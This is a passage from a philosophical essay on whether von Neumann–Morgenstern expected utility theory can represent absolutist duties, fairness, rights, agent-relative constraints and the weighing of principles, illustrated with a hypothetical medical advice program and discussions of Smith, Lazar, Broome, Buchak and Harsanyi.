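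Standard expected utility theory has none of these problems, because splitting an outcome into ten parts also splits its probability, and the parts add up to the same total. Lexicographic utility shares this advantage as long as we count every probability, however small.

### Risk as abnormality

Smith proposes deciding which risks we may ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would require. If a sober driver in a working car killed someone on a short trip, something must have gone wrong, such as the brakes failing or the driver losing consciousness. If someone picks a pill at random from the pile and it is poison, no further explanation is needed, because that pill was as likely to be picked as any other.

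Dividing an outcome can't make every part more abnormal than the whole. "X or Y" can come true through whichever of the two needs less explanation, so its abnormality is the lower of theirs. Smith gives the example of an unprotected visitor to a quarantine ward, who has a 0.8 chance of catching a disease within an hour. The chance of catching it in any particular second averages about 0.0002. But an infection in that second would need no more explanation than one at any other time, so the visitor can't dismiss the danger by considering each second separately.

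Smith's rule discards the outcomes that are too abnormal, adjusts the probabilities of the rest, and then compares options by deaths first and headaches second. It permits the drive to the pharmacy but forbids handing over a pill from the pile, even if only one pill in a billion were poison. Smith can therefore reject the argument about the dropped $10 bill. Being hit by a car while crossing a street would be abnormal, but losing a lottery with one's life at stake would not, so someone can cross the street and refuse the lottery without inconsistency. Continuity fails on this view, because no lottery that might normally end in death is as good as a headache.

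This explains people's reactions well, but it is hard to reconcile with putting lives first. Suppose the friend could cure the headache with a drive that has a one-in-100-million risk of death, or with a pill from a pile in which one pill in a billion is poison. Smith's rule ranks the drive above the pill, although the drive is ten times as likely to kill someone. The difference hardly matters for one friend, but across 100 million headaches we would expect one death from driving and a tenth of a death from the pills. Smith himself is troubled by the related possibility that an abnormal outcome can still be quite probable. He replies that his rule permits people to ignore such an outcome but doesn't require them to, and that the threshold can be stricter when more is at stake.

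### A ceiling on headaches

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk* (2019), Lazar and Lee-Stronach keep Continuity and defend absolutism with ordinary expected utility theory. They propose that additional headaches count for less and less, so that their total never reaches the badness of a death. D. Black also explored this idea in 2020.

For example, let a death have a utility of −1, and let n headaches have a utility of

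−0.01 × n / (n + 99,999).

| Number of headaches | Utility | Highest risk of one death worth taking to prevent them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.0000001 | 1 in 10 million |
| 100,000 | −0.005 | 1 in 200 |
| 1 million | −0.0091 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 billion | −0.009999 | Just under 1 in 100 |

A utility function can imply that nobody should ever cause a certain death, or take even a 1% risk of one, to prevent any number of headaches. It can still permit driving to the pharmacy for a headache remedy, because the risk of death is only one in 100 million. This function has an unusual shape, but it satisfies all four axioms. The vNM theorem is therefore compatible with lexical priority between outcomes that are certain, and conflicts only with extending that priority to every risk.

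The same method works for duties, if we let them affect the utilities of outcomes. The Encyclopedia's entry supposes that saving lives can never add more than 100 to an outcome's utility, while killing an innocent person subtracts 1,000. No number of lives saved would then justify an act that is certain to kill an innocent person, but a large enough number would justify an act with nearly a 10% chance of doing so. A stricter duty would have a larger penalty.

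The drawback is that the importance of a headache then depends on how many other people have one. If nobody else does, preventing the friend's headache justifies a one-in-10-million risk. If a billion strangers already have headaches, preventing it justifies a risk of only about one in a quadrillion, and the drive is forbidden again. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, argues that this kind of problem is general. Given some modest further assumptions, one can't hold both that an important good outranks any amount of a trivial one and that a choice shouldn't depend on people it doesn't affect.

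A ceiling also produces strange attitudes to risk. The Encyclopedia's entry credits Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* with the point that bounded utilities lead to extreme caution near an upper limit and recklessness near a lower one. Suppose a billion people are at risk of a headache. Under one plan, a million of them, chosen by lot, will get one. Under the other, there is a 90% chance that all billion will get one and a 10% chance that nobody will. The first plan has a utility of about −0.0091, and the second has an expected utility of 0.9 × −0.009999, or about −0.0090. The function therefore ranks the second plan higher, even though it raises everyone's chance of a headache from 0.1% to 90%. This ranking violates the Pareto condition when the condition is applied to each person's prospects.

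A different formula could make these oddities appear only at larger numbers, but it couldn't remove them. If preventing one headache justifies a one-in-100-million risk of death, but preventing any number of headaches never justifies a certain death, then preventing 100 million headaches must be worth less than 100 million times as much as preventing one.

Repeated choices also raise the question of whether headaches already cured count towards the ceiling. Lee-Stronach gives the example of a donor with $1,000, who could cure 10,000 headaches, worth 5 units in total, or buy mosquito nets with a 1% chance of saving a life worth 10 units. The nets have an expected value of 0.1 units, so the donor cures the headaches. Then the donor receives another $1,000. If the earlier cures count, curing more headaches is worth only 0.001 units, and the donor should buy the nets. If the count starts afresh,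 the donor should cure headaches again, and could go on doing so forever. Starting afresh also makes it better to donate in instalments than all at once, which is absurd when the same people benefit either way.

Lee-Stronach's tentative solution uses the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve's principle that when people's claims compete, we should disregard any that are much weaker than the strongest. The reason is that we couldn't justify to someone who might die that we let them die to relieve headaches. On this principle, the donor should add up headaches as long as the same people's claims compete, and start a new count when the claimants change. This gives a moral reason for the ceiling, but the reason comes from a view about what we owe each person, and the axioms don't require it.

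### Limits kept outside the function

A designer who dislikes all these functions can enforce a limit outside the utility function. The medical program could exclude every option that breaks a particular rule, then maximise expected utility among the rest. Lazar argues that unless someone works out how duties apply under uncertainty, future AI agents "will all be consequentialists", which is a reason to take such designs seriously.

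Deleting options works best when the rule concerns something the program can easily check, such as whether its own message contains a statement it believes to be false. A rule against causing deaths is much harder to apply, because almost any treatment might cause one. The designer must decide how high the risk of death must be before an option is deleted, and the skier example shows how difficult that is.

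Lee-Stronach proves that a further problem arises if the rule ignores the alternatives. Suppose the program may never recommend drug C, because it is too likely to kill, and one day the only alternative is drug D, which is certain to kill. Drug C is then the patient's only hope, but the program still can't recommend it. In general, a theory can't do all three of these things: forbid some merely risky acts regardless of the alternatives, classify every option as permissible or impermissible, and always permit an option that is sure to be at least as good as the others and might be better. The program could always be allowed to do nothing, but if acting always carries some risk of breaking a rule, it may then never treat anyone.

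A theory can avoid this result by comparing the available options and forbidding those that do worse by the rule. Lee-Stronach argues that even absolutists did something like this. Kant wrote that when grounds of obligation conflict, the stronger ground prevails. Elizabeth Anscombe, who condemned the atomic bombing of Nagasaki as murder, accepted that a careful attack on military targets needn't be murder even if it is certain to kill some innocent people.

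A program that deletes options whose risk of breaking a rule exceeds a limit also conflicts with Independence. Suppose the limit is 0.1. Option A has great benefits and a 0.06 risk of breaking the rule, while option B has no benefits and no risk, so the program prefers A. If each option is mixed with a 5% chance of an outcome that certainly breaks the rule, the mixture with A has a total risk of 0.95 × 0.06 + 0.05 = 0.107, so the program deletes it. The mixture with B has a risk of 0.05 and is allowed. The program therefore prefers the mixture with B, although both mixtures include the same chance of the same outcome. No single utility function can represent these choices, even though the program maximises one among the options it hasn't deleted.

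## Can fairness, rights and duties be written into the outcomes?

A program that deletes options that are too risky violates Independence because of a rule about its own conduct, but a concern for fairness can violate the axiom without any such rule. The best-known example is in Diamond's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), a short comment on Harsanyi's derivation of utilitarianism.

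### A kidney and a coin

In *Fairness and risk attitudes*, Bradley and Stefánsson (2023) present the example as a choice between two patients. A hospital has one donated kidney. Ann and Bob need it equally, would benefit from it equally and have waited equally long. Many people think the hospital should toss a coin rather than just give it to Ann.

Let A be the outcome in which Ann gets the kidney and B the outcome in which Bob does. Their claims are equal, so A ~ B. Independence applies to any third lottery, so we may use A itself, with a probability of ½:

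A ≽ B if and only if ½A + ½A ≽ ½B + ½A.

The mixture on the left is just A, because Ann gets the kidney either way. The mixture on the right is the coin toss. Since A is at least as good as B, A is also at least as good as the toss. But B is at least as good as A too, so by the same reasoning the toss is at least as good as A. The toss and A are therefore equally good, and the fairness of the toss adds no value. No choice of utilities can change this, because the average of two equal numbers is the same number. If Ann's claim were slightly stronger, the toss would be worse than A and better than B.

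One could accept this result and say that the coin is only a safeguard against favouritism, which an unbiased doctor wouldn't need. But Bob would still have a complaint against the unbiased doctor, because his claim was as strong as Ann's and he never had a chance. Diamond thought it matters whether people get a "fair shake".

Broome replied in *Weighing Goods* (1991) that the example describes the outcomes in too little detail. If fairness matters, then "Bob died after a fair chance" and "Bob died because the doctor picked Ann" are different outcomes. We could give "Ann gets the kidney because the doctor picked her" a utility of 1 and "Ann gets it by winning a fair toss" a utility of 1.1, and give the matching outcomes for Bob the same utilities. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.1, while picking either patient has a utility of 1. Independence no longer applies in the way Diamond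 supposed, because the toss isn't a mixture of the two outcomes the doctor could bring about by picking.

The richer descriptions also explain why the hospital should not toss the coin again after it lands heads and Ann wins the kidney. She and Bob still have equal needs, so the reason for tossing rather than choosing seems to apply again. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency*, answer that a policy of tossing again after heads would give Bob an overall chance of ¾ (½ from the original toss and ¼ from the repeat) and leave Ann with only ¼, undoing the fairness of the first toss. This reply works only if the outcome includes the history of the choice.

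Including an outcome's history in its description creates a problem for the theorem, however. The proof uses lotteries between the best and worst outcomes at every probability. Suppose the best outcome is "Ann gets the kidney through a procedure that gave her and Bob equal chances" and the worst is "nobody gets it". A lottery with a 0.9 chance of the best outcome and a 0.1 chance of the worst gives Ann a 0.9 chance of the kidney and Bob none, which contradicts the best outcome's description. Completeness still requires this lottery to be ranked against every other.

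Bradley and Stefánsson therefore prefer a theory in which an outcome's value may depend on the lottery that produced it. A 50% chance of getting a kidney can then be worth more than half the value of getting one, which favours the toss. *Fair Chance and Modal Consequentialism* (Stefánsson 2015) had similarly let the value of what happens depend on what could have happened instead. Bradley and Stefánsson's theory rules out less as a result, and they concede that it may be too permissive without further constraints.

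### How finely may we divide outcomes?

Broome saw the same danger in his own reply. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs his argument about Maurice, a traveller who would rather stay at home than visit Rome, and would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering. But when offered only mountaineering or home, Maurice chooses mountaineering. His preferences are therefore circular, which violates Transitivity.

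Maurice has an explanation. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would look cowardly, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome wouldn't. So there are really two ways of staying at home, and his ranking runs in a straight line:

home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

The explanation is reasonable enough, but anyone can use the same method. The ethics committee that ranked a visit, a phone call and a letter in a circle could distinguish "a visit instead of a phone call" from "a visit instead of a letter", and its ranking would no longer be circular. Broome asked where dividing outcomes like this would end. If people may do it whenever they like, no pattern of choices violates Transitivity, and the other axioms are just as easy to satisfy.

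He proposed two ways of stopping it. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes unless they differ in that way. Either rule requires us to judge whether preferences are reasonable in themselves, as well as whether they are consistent with one another.

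James Dreier suggested a weaker rule, based on asking Maurice whether he would rather stay at home, having turned down Rome, than go mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, but a sincere yes would show that the distinction matters to him. Mamou objects that someone can have a good reason for circular preferences and still answer no, or can answer yes for an unrelated reason. On Mamou's view, decision theory assumes that a description of the outcomes already includes everything relevant to the agent, and cannot be used to judge whether that description is legitimate.

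For ethics, it isn't enough that a difference between outcomes matters to the agent. Suppose a doctor cares whether a kidney goes to a member of their own church. The doctor then sees "a fellow member gets the kidney" and "a stranger gets it" as different outcomes, and a ranking that always puts fellow members higher can satisfy all four axioms. We object because church membership shouldn't matter here and a fair chance should. That is a moral judgement, and someone has to make it before the axioms can exclude anything. A utilitarian who cares only about welfare would judge differently, and would treat getting the kidney by a coin toss and getting it by the doctor's choice as the same outcome.

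### Allais, Buchak and the spread of outcomes

The French economist Allais posed the most famous challenge to Independence in 1953. He used sums of money, but the same structure applies when an aid agency must choose between rescue plans whose results depend on which of 100 lottery tickets is drawn. The last column uses a formula explained below.

| Plan | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 | Expected number saved | Value with caution |
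|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 0 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 1,090 | 990.1 |
| C | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 110 | 12.1 |
| D | 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 200 | 20 |

In the monetary version, many people prefer A to B because A is certain, but prefer D to C because both are long shots and D offers more. These preferences violate independence. A and B have the same result on tickets 12–100, and so do C and D. On the other tickets, A matches C and B matches D, so independence requires anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

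Here too, we could treat the result of ticket 1 under plan B as a different outcome from its result under plan D, and give it a lower utility. Under plan B the agency has given up a rescue that was certain, whereas under plan D nobody was likely to be saved anyway. But the moral case for this distinction is weaker than in the kidney example. Bob can complain that he had no chance, whereas the people who die under plan B had a 99% chance of rescue. The extra element in the outcome seems to be mainly the agency's regret.

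Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), defends Allais's choices without redescribing the outcomes. In her theory, an agent's attitude to risk is separate from the probabilities and utilities, and the agent may reasonably care how an option's possible results are spread out. An option's value is the utility of its worst outcome, plus each successive improvement in utility multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the probability of getting at least that improvement. A cautious agent might use the square of the probability, so an improvement with a 50% chance counts for only a quarter of its size.

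If utility equals the number of people saved, plan B is worth 0 + 1,000 × 0.99² + 1,000 × 0.1² = 990.1, which is less than A's 1,000. Plan D is worth 2,000 × 0.1² = 20, and plan C is worth 1,000 × 0.11² = 12.1. The formula therefore ranks A above B and D above C, as Allais's subjects did, although no vNM utility function can produce both rankings.

Lazar considers Buchak's theory the most promising alternative to expected utility but would put caution into the utilities instead. Buchak's weighting stays the same in every situation, and Lazar thinks that the right degree of caution depends on what is at stake. (Whether an AI system should be cautious in this way is a separate question.)

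Bradley and Stefánsson show that Buchak's theory doesn't explain why it would be better to toss a coin for the kidney. If we apply the theory to the hospital's overall ranking, the toss has two equally good outcomes, so the risk weighting makes no difference. If we apply it to each patient's prospects, using the same squared weights, half a chance is worth only a quarter of a kidney. The two half-chances together are then worth half a kidney, so tossing is worse than giving the kidney to Ann, unless the hospital also has a strong aversion to inequality. Fairness and caution are therefore separate reasons for rejecting Independence, and a theory that accommodates one may make the other harder to explain.

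### Restating duties as rankings

Many duties concern what the agent does, and not only what happens. Suppose the medical program could tell one lie that would stop two other programs from lying to their patients. If each lie has a utility of −1, no matter who tells it, the program should lie, because one lie is better than two. Most people who believe in a duty of honesty would disagree, because they think it is a duty not to lie themselves, rather than to minimise the number of lies in the world.

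Philosophers call the standard repair consequentialising. It restates a duty as a ranking of outcomes that mention who did what. If the program's own lies have a utility of −5 and other programs' lies still have −1, it should refuse to lie, since −2 is better than −5. It may lie to prevent six lies by others. (Absolute prohibitions require stranger functions.)

If the program could lie today to avoid telling two lies tomorrow, a score of −5 per lie means that it should, because −5 is better than −10. To forbid that, the function has to penalise lying *now* more than lying later, so the program will need a different function tomorrow. Two programs with the same duty also need different functions, since each must give its own lies the larger penalty. A function that encodes this duty therefore can't rank outcomes for everybody.

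In *Modelling the moral dimension of decisions*, Colyvan, Cox and Steele (2010) find that some plausible versions of non-consequentialist theories fit standard decision theory, while other versions fit less easily. They conclude that decision theory is not exclusively consequentialist but isn't necessarily neutral either. They add that even a model that gives the right verdicts may not capture the motivation behind them. For example, a model might assign lying a penalty of −5, but a person who tells a patient the truth because the patient is owed it isn't motivated by that penalty.

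Campbell Brown argued in *Consequentialize This* (2011) that some moral theories cannot be recast as consequentialist. Brown's definition of consequentialism requires a ranking that is the same for every agent, so it excludes the function that penalises the program's own lies more heavily. This exclusion is partly a matter of labels, because the utility of an outcome can reflect who the agent is, whether or not we call the result consequentialist, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral decisions explains.

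Brown's other exceptions are more serious for anyone who wants a utility function. Some theories allow moral dilemmas, in which every available act is wrong. A doctor who has promised the last bed to two patients may wrong one of them whoever gets it. A maximising rule cannot allow this when the options are finite, because at least one of them has the highest expected utility and is therefore permissible. Other theories give verdicts that no single ranking could produce across different choices.

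### When the wrong lies in taking the risk

Suppose a surgeon operates while drunk and the patient, by luck, recovers as fully as if the surgeon had been sober. Many people would say the surgeon still wronged the patient by exposing them to needless danger. In the vNM framework, an outcome's utility can't depend on how probable it was or on what else might have happened. The Encyclopedia's entry gives this as a reason to doubt that expected utility suits non-consequentialist ethics, and names Sven-Ove Hansson and Sergio Tenenbaum among the sceptics.

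Lazar accepts the moral point and tries to build it into the utilities. In his view, when a soldier kills an innocent person, the killing is worse the more likely the victim's innocence was when the soldier acted, because taking a greater risk shows the victim greater disrespect.

For example, suppose a killing has a utility of −100 × (1 + p), where p is the probability, at the time of acting, that the act would kill an innocent person, and an act that kills nobody has a utility of 0. A 10% risk then has an expected utility of 0.1 × −110 = −11, and a 20% risk has 0.2 × −120 = −24. Doubling the risk more than doubles the expected disutility, which can't happen if a killing has one fixed utility.

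Suppose someone flips a fair coin to choose between a harmless act and one with a 20% risk of killing an innocent person. The overall risk is 10%, which gives −11. But if we evaluate each act separately and then average, we get half of −24, or −12. The vNM framework treats the two-stage and one-stage versions as the same lottery, so the two calculations should agree. They disagree because the description of the outcome contains a probability, which changes when we mix the lotteries. The phrase "after a fair chance" caused the same problem in the kidney example.

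Lazar rejects the theorem as a justification for expected utility in ethics, partly because the axioms require only consistency, and it is "perfectly possible to be a consistent moral monster." He also rejects the argument that maximising pays off in the long run, since people who believe in duties don't think that good results later excuse a wrong now. He still accepts that we can compare the strength of moral reasons and that a reason should count in proportion to its probability.

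He defends proportional weighting by arguing that any verdict we could reach by adjusting the weight on a probability, we could also reach by adjusting the utility. So an adjustment made for moral reasons belongs in the utility. But this also shows that the formula excludes little, because without a moral theory to fix the utilities, it can fit the views of the drunk surgeon's critics and defenders equally well.

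Tenenbaum objects to the multiplication itself in a 2017 article subtitled *Against the Multiplicative Model*. Lazar cites that article for one alternative, which relies on what an agent believes outright. For instance, a jury must decide whether it believes beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant is guilty, and does not multiply how bad a wrongful conviction would be by its probability. Lazar argues only that probabilities are a respectable basis for a moral theory, and doesn't try to refute this approach.

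Hansson thinks that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it belongs to an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Drivers endanger one another, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel. A factory would fail this test if its fumes were equally dangerous to neighbours who gained nothing from it. A designer could try to add "as part of an equitable system" to the description of each outcome, but would first have to decide which systems are equitable.

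### Permission to do less than the best

Adding detail to the outcomes can't make a utility function represent the permission to do less than the best. A rule that maximises utility permits both keeping a kidney and giving it to a stranger only if the two options have equal utility. Any small increase in the good that the donation would do then makes donating compulsory, whereas most people think it would remain optional. Lazar criticises Colyvan and colleagues for overlooking this permission, which he considers the hardest feature of duty-based ethics to model.

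He traces the difficulty to the assumption that moral reasons have only one kind of strength, and tests it with three runaway trolleys:

- A trolley is about to kill ten people, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill two. You may divert it.
- One trolley is about to kill ten people and another is about to kill your son. You can stop only one. You may save your son.
- A trolley is about to kill your son, and you can divert it onto a track where it will kill two people. You may not divert it.

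If moral reasons are weighed on a single scale, saving ten people outweighs not killing two, and saving your son outweighs saving the ten. Saving your son should then outweigh not killing two, but it doesn't. Lazar's explanation is that reasons can justify an act without requiring it. Saving ten people is important enough to justify killing two but not to require you to let your son die, whereas the duty not to kill two people is important enough to require that.

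Similar patterns violate Transitivity if we read A ≽ B as "it is permissible to do A rather than B". In an example from Frances Kamm, you may play golf rather than save a drowning child at great risk to yourself, and you may save the child rather than keep an appointment. But you may not play golf rather than keep the appointment.

Lazar's solution still uses expected utility to rank acts, but replaces the rule that you must choose the best one. You may do less than the best if every better act would either require an unreasonable sacrifice from you or be better only because it benefits you. Refusing to donate a kidney can then be permissible even though donating is better.

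This exemption protects the agent's own interests, so it would do little for a medical program that has none at stake. But it still matters for the program's advice. If the program told every healthy visitor to donate a kidney because donating has the highest expected utility, it would be presenting a generous act as a duty.

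## Do the axioms say how to weigh one principle against another?

Suppose the designers of the medical program have decided which details of an outcome matter, and have worked out an honesty ranking and a patient-distress ranking that both obey the vNM axioms. The program still needs a single overall ranking. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if the overall ranking also obeys the axioms, and never goes against the separate rankings when they agree, it must be a weighted sum of their utilities. This result supports combining the principles into one function much better than the vNM theorem does, but it doesn't determine the weights.

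### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi had people in mind, not principles. His theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries obeys the vNM axioms.
2. Society's ranking of lotteries obeys them too.
3. If one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good for society. If it is also better for someone, it is better for society. (This is the Pareto condition.)

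It follows that society's ranking has a utility function of the form

U = c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ,

where each u is one person's vNM utility function, each w is a positive weight and c is a constant.

The proof is easiest to see with two people, Ann and Bob. Every lottery gives each of them an expected utility, so we can plot each lottery as a point on a graph, with Ann's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. Two lotteries at the same point are equally good for both people, so by the Pareto condition they are equally good for society. Society's expected utility therefore depends only on where the lottery falls on the graph.

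If two lotteries are mixed half and half, the mixture lies midway between their points, and society's expected utility for it is midway between the values for the two lotteries. The same holds for any other proportions, so society's expected utility changes at a constant rate along every straight line and must have the form c + w₁u₁ + w₂u₂. The Pareto condition makes it increase with both u₁ and u₂, so both weights are positive.

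Hänni proves a version with a weaker third premise, which requires only that society be indifferent when everyone is. The weights can then be negative, and even a society that tried to minimize total utility would satisfy the premises. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, chooses the weaker premise because society may want to side against a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent between two options.

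### Putting principles in place of people

The proof still works if we replace Ann and Bob with ethical principles. If one principle is honesty and the other is limiting patient distress, any overall ranking that meets the premises can be represented by a weighted sum of the two principles' utilities. But some of the premises are harder to accept for principles than for people.

A person can report which risks they would take, but for a principle like honesty, somebody has to judge which gambles are as good as partial disclosure. Hänni doubts that single virtues come with rankings of this kind. Wedgwood is more optimistic in *The Reasons Aggregation Theorem*, which applies Harsanyi's theorem to reasons for action. He traces these reasons to values such as fidelity, fairness and beneficence, and suggests that assessing uncertain prospects is part of any value's "job description". For example,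 a defence lawyer who doesn't yet know the verdict can call it good that the jury reached it quickly. This shows that we apply values to uncertain prospects, but not that we do so as the axioms require, and Wedgwood says only that this is arguable.

The theorem's assumption that everyone uses the same probabilities is easier to satisfy with principles than with people. People often disagree about the facts, but principles have no beliefs, so the program can use its own probabilities for all of them.

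The Pareto condition is stronger than it seems. Suppose the program could also send the patient a letter in technical language, which scores 0.5 on both principles. A coin toss between full disclosure and silence also has an expected utility of 0.5 on both, so the condition requires the overall ranking to treat the letter and the toss as equally good. An ethics committee might well disagree, because the letter gives each patient some honesty and some comfort, while the toss gives each patient all of one and none of the other.

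The committee could reply that balance is a further principle, which the letter satisfies better. Hedden and Muñoz (2023), in *Dimensions of value*, defend the Pareto condition this way against Chang, who had argued that improving a life in one respect can make it worse overall. For example, if a life scores 50 for pleasure and 50 for meaning, doubling the pleasure might make it lopsided. Hedden and Muñoz answer that if lopsidedness makes a life worse, then balance is one of the respects that count. Suppose balance is minus twice the gap between the other two scores. The original life is then (50, 50, 0) and the more pleasant one is (100, 50, −100). The second life is now worse in balance, so the Pareto condition doesn't rank it above the first. Similarly, because a person can take too many risks, Hedden and Muñoz assess courage by how close someone comes to the right amount of risk-taking.

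These replies are reasonable, but they make the condition less informative. Hedden and Muñoz define a dimension of value partly as something that affects overall value, so any apparent counterexample can show that the list of dimensions was wrong. A committee can always add dimensions to its list, much as it can always describe outcomes in more detail, and it needs moral judgment to know when to stop.

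Incomparability also means that an option can be better by one principle and not worse by any other without being better overall, as Hedden and Muñoz show using a case from Caspar Hare. In a version with three patients, an interpreter is incomparable with both 10 hours and 11 hours of counselling for each patient.

| | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First patient | Interpreter | 11 hours | 10 hours |
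| Second patient | 10 hours | Interpreter | 11 hours |
| Third patient | 11 hours | 10 hours | Interpreter |

Plan A is better than plan B for the third patient and not worse for the others. In the same way, B is better than C because of the first patient, and C is better than A because of the second. The tempting principle therefore ranks the plans in a circle. Harsanyi's own condition avoids this because it requires the better option to be at least as good in every respect, and an option that is incomparable in some respect doesn't meet that requirement.

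### A reason to have an exchange rate

*A fungibility theorem* reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that anyone's overall ranking obeys the axioms. Its author, the forum writer Nisan, restates a result by Stuart Armstrong about policies, which are plans for every situation an agent might meet. Suppose each policy has an expected score on each value, and the agent can always choose between two policies at random, with any probabilities. By the theorem, if a policy can't be improved on one value without getting worse on another, it has the highest weighted sum of scores for some set of non-negative weights.

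The reason can be seen on a graph with honesty on the horizontal axis and avoiding distress on the vertical. Full disclosure is at (1, 0), partial disclosure at (0.6, 0.6) and silence at (0, 1), and random mixtures of the three fill the triangle between them. The policies that can't be improved on one score without lowering the other lie on the triangle's upper-right edge, which runs from full disclosure through partial disclosure to silence. Points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line whose slope depends on the weights. Sliding this line outwards increases the sum, so the last point or points of the triangle it touches are the best policies for those weights. Because the triangle has no dents, every policy on the upper-right edge is among the best for some choice of weights.

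Partial disclosure is best as long as neither principle has more than 60% of the total weight. Full disclosure is best if honesty has more than that, and silence is best if distress does. The theorem rules out wasteful policies, such as tossing a coin between full disclosure and silence, but it doesn't rule out any of the three original options.

The theorem depends on the assumption that policies can be chosen at random. Suppose partial disclosure scored only 0.4 by each principle. Neither full disclosure nor silence would score higher by both principles, yet no weights would make partial disclosure best. One principle always has at least half the weight, so either full disclosure or silence has a weighted sum of at least 0.5, compared with 0.4 for partial disclosure. The theorem still holds, because the coin toss scores 0.5 by both principles and so improves on partial disclosure. But a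 hospital may have good reasons not to let a coin decide whether patients learn their diagnosis, and if it excludes random policies, the theorem no longer applies.

The practical lesson is that the program should trade one principle against another at a consistent rate. Suppose it gives up 0.3 units of honesty in one ward to reduce distress by 0.1 units, but in another ward refuses to give up 0.1 units of honesty to reduce distress by 0.2. If it reversed both decisions, it would gain 0.2 units of honesty and reduce distress by 0.1 units overall. Using any single exchange rate would prevent this waste.

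Commenters including Wei Dai objected that a sensible procedure need not use fixed weights. For example, two people who bargain over each joint purchase might never waste anything, yet the weights implied by their deals could change with the goods on offer. Nisan replied that someone who assigns probabilities to the choices they might face can pick one policy for all of them, and one set of weights then fits that policy. But different probabilities can lead to different weights, and people can't use the weights to reach a bargain if the weights can only be calculated afterward. Even a commenter who defended the theorem conceded that it doesn't show how to choose the weights, except that they shouldn't be negative.

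### How a change of scale changes the winner

We can see the problem by adding up the medical program's utilities in different ways.

| Option | Original utilities | Distress utilities × 10 | Both scales reset to 0–1 after adding a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial disclosure | 1.2 | 6.6 | 1.4 |
| Silence | 1 | 10 | 1.5 |
| Lie | not available | not available | 1 |

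With the original utilities and equal weights, partial disclosure has the highest total. Multiplying every distress utility by 10 doesn't change how that principle ranks the options, but silence then comes out far ahead. Harsanyi's theorem is consistent with both results, because multiplying a principle's utilities by 10 has the same effect on the sum as multiplying its weight by 10. "Equal weights" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how large a unit of honesty is compared with a unit of distress.

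An obvious remedy is to put every principle on a scale from 0 for its worst option to 1 for its best. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, derive this method for people's preferences by adding axioms to Harsanyi's. The most important is anonymity, which requires that swapping preferences between people make no difference. The others limit how far other alternatives may affect a comparison. Given enough possible alternatives, these axioms imply that we should scale each person's utilities from 0 to 1 and add them up with equal weight. The ends of each scale come from the options on the current menu in one version, and from everything possible in the setting in the other.

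The last column of the table shows what can happen when the options on the menu set the ends of the scale. Suppose the program could also lie that the results are fine, which spares the patient as much distress as silence does. As before, adding the lie to the honesty scale raises silence to 0.5 and partial disclosure to 0.8, so silence now has the higher total. Adding the lie switches the program's choice from partial disclosure to silence, even though the program doesn't choose the lie. If all possible outcomes set the ends of the scale instead, the menu no longer matters, but the result depends on the worst lie included among those outcomes.

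Anonymity, which expresses impartiality between people, is also much less plausible for principles. It would mean that a rule against rudeness counts as much as a rule against killing, once both are on the same scale. Even between people, equal weighting is one moral choice among several. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) lists it alongside weighting by population and protecting whoever does worst, and notes that these rules "encode different normative priorities".

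Wedgwood accepts that the weights can't come from the values themselves, since each value has its own scale. He thinks they come from the agent's practical reason, as judgments of how important each value is. The facts of a situation may determine one correct weighting or permit a range. If they permit a range, a saintly person might give morality unusually great weight compared with self-interest, and a less saintly person might be equally reasonable.

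Wedgwood also allows that the weights might depend on which values are at stake. For example, fidelity might usually outweigh beneficence when only those two conflict, but not when fairness is also involved. He raises this possibility, without claiming that it happens, to show that adding up reasons is compatible with the view of philosophers such as Jonathan Dancy, who think that a consideration's force varies with its context. But if the weights do vary, a machine can't use the same weighted sum in every situation.

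*The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin to argue, more pessimistically, that there are no correct weights to find if liberty, mercy and honesty have no common measure. It adds that giving an AI system written principles instead of numbers doesn't avoid the problem, because the system must still decide which principle takes priority in each case. The axioms alone don't show that there are no correct weights. They leave the weights undetermined, and moral argument might still show that some are better than others. Some writers interpret the weights as probabilities that a moral theory is true, and others estimate them from surveys, but both methods rely on information from outside the axioms.

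### Are the utilities amounts of goodness?

Even if everyone agreed on the weights, it might be unclear what the program was adding up. Suppose each person's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. In one society, one person has 100 units of welfare and another has none. In a second society, both have 49. The first has more total welfare, 100 units against 98, but its utilities add up to 10, against 14 in the second. Someone who follows Harsanyi's formula with equal weights will therefore choose the second society, while a utilitarian will choose the first.

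Sen's objection to Harsanyi's defence of utilitarianism is, at its core, that nothing connects vNM utility with well-being. The economist John Weymark took up the objection and added that even the formula's linear form depends on an arbitrary decision to represent rankings by vNM utilities. Other numbers could represent the same rankings, and the formula would then be nonlinear.

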